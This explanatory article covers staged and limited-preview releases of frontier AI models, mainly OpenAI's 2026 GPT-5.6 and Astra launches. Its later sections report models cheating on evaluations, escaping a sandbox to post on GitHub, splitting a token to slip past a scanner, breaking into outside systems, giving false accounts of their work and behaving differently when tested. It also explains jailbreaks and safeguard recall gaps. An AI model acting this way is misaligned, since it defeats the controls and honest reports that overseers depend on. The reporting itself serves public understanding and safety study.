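# Staged and limited-preview releases of frontier AI models

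## What releasing a frontier model involves

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new flagship model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and two smaller ones, Terra and Luna. It published prices and benchmark scores the same day, but almost nobody could use the models. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned a general release in the coming weeks.

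Sol is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers often release such models in planned stages, each of which reaches more people or unlocks more capability than the last. This practice, called staged release, goes back at least to 2019. In 2026, US officials began to influence when the first stage starts, who takes part and how long it lasts.

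### From training to the public

When training ends, the developer has a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. Other people can use it only through someone who has both.

The developer's own staff are the first users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research the model runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what it can reach. Internal deployment takes it out of the sandbox so that employees can use it for ordinary work. It can then reach the internet and the company's Slack channels and source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the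 same post. A model can do damage even before it leaves the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Outside testers usually get the model before customers do, and some continue testing after release. They include contractors who try to get past the model's safeguards, independent research groups and government scientists. They can also be given more access than customers get. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has said that developers frequently supply it with models with reduced or no safeguards, so that it can measure what the models can do and not just what the finished products allow.

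Selected customers then use the model for real work, on provisional terms. In the GPT‑5.6 preview, they used it through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the API. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive answers. At general release, the developer opens the API to any eligible customer and usually adds the model to an app such as ChatGPT.

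Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that OpenAI and Anthropic favour closed frontier models, while Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face favour open weights.

### What a developer can take back

As long as a model runs on the developer's machines, Toh and Jain note, the developer can still monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model after release. The developer loses these powers over any copy that somebody has downloaded. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, connect it to other tools and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

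Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safety training cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2‑Chat 70B, an open-weight Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Safety tests on the published model are therefore a poor guide to the versions other people make from it. Other researchers stripped protections from a closed model through its provider's paid fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on a customer's own examples, but there the provider could notice and cut them off.

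Open-weight models also have benefits, since people can run them privately, adapt them to languages that big companies neglect, and audit them without asking permission. Toh and Jain accept these benefits for weaker models and object only to open-weight releases at the frontier, where an uncontrolled copy could do much more harm.

Withdrawing hosted access stops further use, but users keep whatever the model has already produced. If that includes a working method of attacking a piece of software, closing the account does not help the software's owner. Users can also try to copy a hosted model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI searches for customers who do this.

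### The release gradient and structured access

Much of the vocabulary for these choices comes from two papers that predate the current models. One of them, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
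| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a set period | OpenAI's GPT‑2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Programmable access, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT‑3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT‑175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

A more open release lets outsiders study and audit a system more thoroughly, but gives the developer less control over misuse. Keeping a system more closed preserves that control, but also leaves the power that comes with it in the hands of a few rich companies. Solaiman treats this as a trade-off in which no level of openness is neutral.

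Staged release fits a little awkwardly in the list because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe a kind of access. The standard example is GPT‑2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Anyone can now download all four. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it first offered as a hosted model. The weights leaked 12 days later. A staged release needs security as well as a timetable, because the developer can no longer control the later stages if the weights leak during an early one.

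Solaiman also distinguishes the level of access from gating, the decision to admit only certain people. A developer who gates a hosted model can later revoke a user's access. Gating a downloadable model is less effective because researchers share files with colleagues, but it still makes access somewhat harder. People who weren't admitted can also reach a hosted model when customers share passwords or screens.

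Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, had started from a different question. Earlier debate about AI publication asked which information developers should share and which they should hold back. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. A developer can lend the tool and keep the file, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building without giving anyone the building. Structured access is his name for a controlled interaction of this sort, and it has two parts:

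- Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and with which capabilities. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure, for instance by vetting applicants.
- Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls.

In his view, withholding information does not achieve the same thing, because good and bad uses of a model require the same knowledge. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. The researchers published the model without the final piece of code needed to generate replies. Users who found substitute code online could use the full chatbot, while the others could not make it talk at all.

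One objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power over everyone else. Shevlane replied that it need not, since developers could pass decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate them. That answers the worry about companies, but it moves the power to someone else, and whoever then chooses the users faces the same questions about fairness and accountability.

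### Safeguards, jailbreaks and system cards

Structured access only works if its controls, now called safeguards, hold. Developers normally use several at once. For GPT‑5.6, OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks. Separate programs called classifiers check the output for cyber and biological misuse as the model generates it. In higher-risk cases, a classifier warning can pause the answer while a larger model checks the whole conversation, and the system withholds the answer if that model classifies it as impermissible. Warnings can also trigger a review of the customer's account, which may reveal a pattern that no single conversation would show.

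Safeguards of this kind block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones. Someone looking for a security hole to repair asks many of the same questions as someone who wants to break in. OpenAI warned its preview customers to expect some wrongly blocked or delayed requests.

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, for example by disguising the purpose of a request. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests and settings, because one discovery can open up a whole category of prohibited help. They look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system before others do. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (counted in units of Nvidia's A100 chip) on automated red-teaming of GPT‑5.6 and hired human experts as well. That figure measures effort and doesn't show how many jailbreaks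 remained. OpenAI expected more to turn up, and it keeps a process for reproducing and fixing new ones. This process works only if the developer hosts the model, because it can't fix copies on other people's computers.

Developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. GPT‑5.6 had one from the first day of its preview, with fuller evaluation results to follow at general release. The developer writes the card, and during a limited preview most outside readers cannot try the model to check the card's claims.

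### Capability thresholds

How strong a model's safeguards must be depends on what it can do, so several developers have written safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities that trigger particular precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

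In cybersecurity a model is at the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or it might automate the search for vulnerabilities that matter in practice and the means to exploit them. Critical is a much higher bar, which a model can meet in either of two ways:

- With suitable tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)
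- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to outsiders. At the Critical threshold, the obligation begins during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The 2025 text also commits OpenAI to halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate.

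Words like "many" and "reasonably" leave much to judgement. OpenAI put GPT‑5.6 Sol below Critical because, in tests with the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete one by itself. The company conceded that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for the phased release.

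A model's risk rating does not determine how its developer will release it. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra, and it paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for a public release with limited cyber capabilities, as Financial Express reported in *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. GPT‑6 Cyber, a more specialised model, got the same rating in November but went only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

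The framework also does not bind the developer as a law would. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, and an internal advisory group recommends what each model requires. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, with a board committee overseeing the process. OpenAI can also change the text, and was doing so in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The main outside check on Astra was OpenAI's promise to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test its cyber capabilities before release.

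### The US agencies

Six federal bodies recur in the events of 2026.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| Department of Commerce | Promotes and regulates trade, restricts sensitive exports, and houses the government's AI testing centre |
| CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026 | Tests frontier models, often before release, and serves as the industry's main contact in government |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications and protects classified systems; under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on early government access, its director determines which models count as "covered" |
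| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to defend their networks |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cybersecurity policy from within the White House |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president on science and technology |

The testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By the time it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had not yet seen.

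ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the US AI testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and reported that it had no permanent director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more influence and perhaps more money. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so the public has one fewer independent account to compare with a developer's system card.

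## Why developers release in steps, and what limited use can teach them

Developers who release in steps do so partly because they expect their tests, and therefore their system cards, to have missed something. OpenAI calls its version of this policy "iterative deployment". It puts one system after another into real use, watches what happens, and uses what it learns to decide how to release the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, also lists staged release to limited groups of users among the ways a company can reduce risk.

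The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Laboratory tests miss some of the behaviour that appears when people use a model for real work.
2. A mistake costs less when few people have the model.
3. People and institutions need time to adapt to what a new model can do.
4. A developer can widen or withdraw access as evidence arrives.
5. So a developer should release a model in steps, and let the evidence from each step decide whether and when the next one begins.

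People would need time to adapt even if a developer's tests were perfect. The rest of the argument holds only if the developer looks for problems during each stage, waits long enough to see them, and is willing to stop if they turn up. At most, the premises show that several steps are better than one for a model the developer is going to release anyway. None of them is a reason to release any particular model.

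### GPT‑2's four steps

When OpenAI announced GPT‑2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of the four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the other three. Model size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights.

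| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement and a research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts, and a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector for GPT‑2 text |

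OpenAI does not seem to have planned the whole staged release from the start. MIT Technology Review reported that the company first withheld the full model and only switched to a "staged release" in May. Some researchers approved of the caution, while others called it a publicity stunt.

OpenAI wanted time to study each size before releasing a larger one. It also wanted to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to learn to mistrust what it read a little more. Four research organisations got early access to the larger versions, under a contract or through a secure interface, after what Solaiman and colleagues call extensive negotiation.

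By August, OpenAI's research partners at Cornell had shown readers articles written by GPT‑2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had helped select the GPT‑2 samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious. In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI counted the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model.

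A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT‑2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it pointed out that capable people could build such a model without its help.

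Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and saw some people, mostly with little technical skill, discussing misuse of GPT‑2. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and they found no sign of anyone writing code for misuse. They also admitted that more skilled criminal groups and states would be difficult to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

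By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers released larger language models before November. OpenAI finished its plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. GPT‑2 is decent evidence that staged release gives researchers time to work, but weak evidence that it prevents harm, since the full model might have done little harm even if OpenAI had released it in February. OpenAI also could not restrict access again after releasing a version, because anyone could download it.

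### From GPT‑2 to the current policy

OpenAI gained the power to withdraw access in 2020, when it offered GPT‑3 through an API and kept the weights private. Customers joined a waiting list, which the company dropped in November 2021.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned the practice into a general policy in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do.) He argued that releasing weaker systems first would avoid having to get a very powerful one right on the first try, and that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to respond. He accepted that deployment had downsides, including a faster and less safe race, and said OpenAI would change course if they outweighed the benefits.

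In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it now expected AI to improve continuously, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. It attributed its caution over GPT‑2 to its earlier view that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap.

The current version makes weaker claims about what testing can do and also covers use inside the company. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, OpenAI concedes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing has to be combined with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back. The GPT‑5.6 preview applied the same idea to customers and was partly meant to test whether the new safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

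### What tests missed in 2026

GPT‑5.6 Sol was difficult to measure even before it reached its first customers. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Sol cheated on the tests. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same test software, and it got three very different results depending on how it scored those attempts.

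| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look weaker than it is, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the ones METR most needed. The lowest estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest was about 24 times greater, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not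 consider any of the three estimates robust.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR said this review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

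The cheating also somewhat reassured METR, because a model that misbehaves openly is easier to catch. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. Checking for this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a release.

OpenAI's July report is better evidence that using a model reveals things its tests missed. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying to get around them.

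OpenAI described two incidents in detail. In one, staff gave the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub.

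In the other, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that held them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It said in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss this because each step looks harmless by itself.

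OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. One of these was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention.

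This supports the first premise, although in neither case did real use mean a customer doing ordinary work. The NanoGPT incident happened during an internal evaluation, and the other also involved an evaluation server. The failures appeared because staff gave the model long, open-ended tasks and watched everything it did, while the standard tests had looked for other problems. Someone who opposes early release could accept OpenAI's whole account and conclude that companies should use new models in-house for longer before giving them to anyone else.

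The second premise, that mistakes do less harm at small scale, also needs qualifying. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July had no customers at the time, and OpenAI was only testing them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which discusses the incident, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. Having few users limits how many people can misuse a model, but it does much less to limit what the model can do in a single run if it escapes containment.

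### GPT‑6.1 Astra, a stage that ended in no release

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it would also use outside tools when that was unsafe.

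The fault seems to have come with an improvement. Earlier models sometimes gave up before finishing a hard task, which OpenAI calls laziness, and GPT‑6.1 did this less often. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on how hard it is to build an agent that pushes through obstacles and still stays within its permissions. The long-running model OpenAI had paused earlier in the year had much the same problem.

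Here laboratory tests found the fault before any customer had the model, so the value of learning from use isn't an argument against testing. The episode also shows that a developer will sometimes refuse to move to the next stage, even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI announced its decision not to proceed just before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

But tests of the same model can seem to conflict. OpenAI had reported that the original GPT‑6 Astra was better than GPT‑5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. A model may behave better in most office tasks and worse in a simulated cyberattack, so both findings can be true, and a decision based on only one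 of them could easily go wrong.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT‑6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception". According to the card's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, the new models did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is at least related to the dishonesty that had counted against GPT‑6.1. According to the same summary, GPT‑6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and the developer has to rely more on watching it there.

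### How much a trouble-free preview proves

Suppose that selected partners use a model for some weeks and nothing serious goes wrong. How rare must serious events be?

Suppose each use has the same probability p of a serious event, independent of the other uses. The probability of n uses without an event is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. With any higher p, at least one event would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

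So we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Suppose 20 partners in a hypothetical preview make 50,000 requests each, for a total of one million. If none of those requests leads to a serious event, the upper bound on the rate of such events is 3 per million. At that bound, a public release that receives a billion requests a day could still cause up to 3,000 serious events a day.

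The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but a preview of this size can't show which. The next table shows how likely such a preview would be to reveal a problem at various rates.

| True rate of the event | Chance of seeing it at least once in a million requests | Events per day at a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 1,000 |
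| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 |

Previews are therefore good at finding common faults but bad at finding rare ones. If the safeguards wrongly block one legitimate request in a thousand, the partners will see this happen about a thousand times. But to bring the upper bound down to one event a day, the 20 partners would have to make 3 billion requests, or 150 million each, without a single event.

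The real upper bound is usually higher than the formula gives, because the uses are not independent. A company may send 50,000 similar requests through the same software. If the danger depends on how each customer has connected the model to its own systems, a million requests from 20 customers test only 20 set-ups. With 20 trouble-free trials, the upper bound is about 14%, so as many as one customer in seven might still have the problem.

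The formula also assumes that somebody notices every event. If partners notice only one in ten, the bound rises tenfold, to 30 per million. If a model conceals misbehaviour, as METR reported of Sol, people may miss the events that matter most.

The calculation does not work for misuse. The rate of successful misuse depends on how many requests come from attackers and how often the safeguards fail against them. Suppose that after release, one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker and the safeguards fail against a tenth of those. A billion requests a day would then lead to 1,000 successful misuses daily. The preview may have no attackers, in which case there will be no misuse whether the safeguards would stop every attack or none. A developer picks its partners because they are unlikely to attack anyone, so their good behaviour is little evidence about people who would.

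Adding more vetted partners doesn't fix this. Attackers also look for weak points and share what works, so one discovery can raise the failure rate for everybody at once. Red-teaming is better evidence because the testers are trying to break the safeguards, but it measures how much effort that takes, not how often it will happen in public. OpenAI's monitoring of forums in 2019 targeted the right people, but it covered only those who talked openly.

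A preview can have other purposes, such as giving defenders a head start. But a developer that cites an uneventful preview as proof of safety is claiming too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns that safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify a release, cannot rule out unknown risks, and that relying on them may create a false sense of safety where failures are unpredictable and severe.

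### Objections to iterative deployment

Miles Brundage, a lead author of the GPT‑2 report, worries that the policy can become an excuse for racing. He had left OpenAI by the time it published its 2025 account of its safety policy, which he criticised publicly. He said the GPT‑2 release had been cautious and incremental from the beginning and had not depended on a belief in a sudden leap to AGI. He feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that it would keep releasing models unless people with concerns had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

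OpenAI can answer that it does stop. In 2026 it paused a model in internal use, shelved GPT‑6.1, and temporarily stopped training its most capable systems. Rai notes that Altman himself joined the calls for a slower pace that September. These decisions were real sacrifices for a company in what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as a heated battle with Anthropic. However, the pauses were short, and each time OpenAI decided for itself when it had learned enough to continue. Mowshowitz thinks even steady test scores are a bad sign, because he expects the challenge to grow and the tests to become more misleading as models improve. On that view, a developer can pass every stage and still fall behind the growing challenge. I find Brundage's worry hard to dismiss, since the five-step argument doesn't require a developer to slow down between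 models.

Toh and Jain argue that some releases cannot be undone, and they focus on published weights. The usual response is to keep the model on the developer's own servers, which is a good answer to most problems.

It doesn't cover everything, as the NanoGPT incident showed on a small scale. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the new method and used it in their own entries, and several later records cite it. This leak was harmless and even useful, but if the submission had contained a working cyberattack, closing it would have come just as late. Stopping a running model also takes time. Mint reported that when an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run went on for about two and a half hours before it was stopped.

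Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that developers cannot learn gradually if capabilities jump. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers normally learn from their failures, but that nobody would be left to learn from the first failure of an AI powerful enough to overpower humanity. Lessons from weaker systems might not carry over, because those systems could not have taken control.

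OpenAI's reply assumes that progress is continuous, with each model only somewhat more capable than the last, so that experience with one is a fair guide to the next. Events in 2026 gave this assumption mixed support. OpenAI placed Sol below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in late June and put Astra above it in early September. It anticipated the change and slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, so this was not the kind of jump that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But OpenAI could learn only a limited amount from Sol's customers about a model with abilities that Sol lacked. The two sides disagree about whether warning signs of dangerous abilities will appear in weaker models. A run of successful releases cannot settle that, since both sides expect things to go well until the models are strong enough to be dangerous.

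The last difficulty is time. Solaiman observed in 2023 that there is no standard interval between stages, but serious research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. GPT‑2's four steps took nine months. GPT‑6 Astra launched to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

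Developers also retire models quickly. GPT‑5.6 Sol is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December, 180 days after its preview began, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). The staged release of GPT‑2 lasted longer than that. OpenAI says it generally retires models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones. One user complained that Sol was the only model usable for cybersecurity research.

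Developers can learn some things about their product quickly, which is a fair argument for short stages. A few days of heavy use will expose a safeguard that blocks ordinary work, and a good monitor can catch a misbehaving agent within minutes. But schools, courts and hospitals adapt more slowly, as do the researchers who study them, so a stage that lasts a few days gives everyone except the developer almost no time to prepare.

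## How a limited preview differs from general availability

The limited preview of GPT‑5.6 lasted 13 days, from 26 June 2026 until the public launch on 9 July. A limited preview gives selected users access to a model on provisional terms, whereas general availability opens it to any eligible customer on standard terms. The products, safeguards and published evidence may also change, though not always when access widens.

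OpenAI described the conditions of the preview to customers in a help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. It also published a system card for each stage, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* on 26 June 2026 and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* on 9 July 2026.

| | Limited preview, 26 June | General availability, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 20 invited organisations | Any eligible customer in a supported country, though only paying ChatGPT customers get Sol |
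| Products | API and Codex, with separate approval for each | ChatGPT, Codex and the API |
| Safeguards | Sufficient "for the preview period", in OpenAI's judgement | Sufficient for general availability, in OpenAI's judgement |
| False refusals | Expected; partners report them to OpenAI | Still expected; users can retry on a weaker model |
| Price | Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens | API charges, or a ChatGPT subscription with usage limits |
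| Service terms | Each customer's own agreement with OpenAI | Standard terms of use |
| Monitoring and retention | Automated checks and account review, under OpenAI's existing retention rules | Much the same, extended to ChatGPT |
| Published evaluation | A preview system card and selected benchmarks | A fuller card with more outside testing |
| Withdrawal | Disrupts a few customers who knew the terms were provisional | Disrupts everyone who has come to rely on the model |

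(A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.)

### Who could use it, and where

The figure of about 20 partners comes from *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin reported that the US government approved each partner. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

There was no application form or waiting list. OpenAI chose among organisations that already had an account representative, which ruled out individuals and any company too small to have one. An organisation that accepted an invitation and enrolled still had to wait for OpenAI to activate its access. Customers who had tested an earlier alpha version had no guaranteed place, and neither did members of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers. In *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread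 on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked how to enrol "without being a f500 or famous person". (An F500 company is one of the 500 largest in the United States.)

This selection limits what OpenAI could learn from the preview. It would get feedback from large customers it already knew, but none from people using the models in ChatGPT, because the preview didn't include ChatGPT.

OpenAI also studied ChatGPT users by taking past conversations with GPT‑5.5, removing the last answer and having Sol write a new one. Software then checked the new answers against OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI forecast about as many violations overall from Sol as from GPT‑5.5. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, while prohibited answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT‑5.5, whose real rates it knew, the median estimate was off by a factor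 of 1.2.

This accuracy is fairly good for rare events, and the method puts no user at risk. But the people in those conversations were talking to an older model, so the replay can't show what they would ask of a more capable one. It also replaces only one answer, which makes it a poor test of an agent that works alone for hours. A preview can fill both gaps if the partners use the model for demanding work.

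The public launch was also slightly staggered. Techopedia reported that the rollout began worldwide on 9 July and that OpenAI expected it to take up to 24 hours. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers got Sol in ChatGPT, while Free and Go customers got only Terra, inside two work tools. According to a later OpenAI help page, *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT*, Luna is becoming the default for Free and Go customers, who still can't use Sol. Access to the best model therefore still has conditions after general availability, but people can look them up and meet them, usually by paying, without waiting for an invitation.

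### What changed in the safeguards

From the first day of the GPT‑5.6 preview, OpenAI gave Sol and Terra a new safeguard called activation classifiers, programs that read patterns inside the model while it writes. As with the other classifiers, a warning pauses the answer for a second check.

OpenAI measured its monitoring by recall, the share of harmful examples the system catches. It used a deliberately difficult test set, so the figures don't describe ordinary traffic. Overall recall for biology was 94.8% in both cards. For cybersecurity, it was 81.6% in June and 80.6% in July. The monitors missed about one in five of the hard cybersecurity examples both times, and the preview made no visible difference to that rate.

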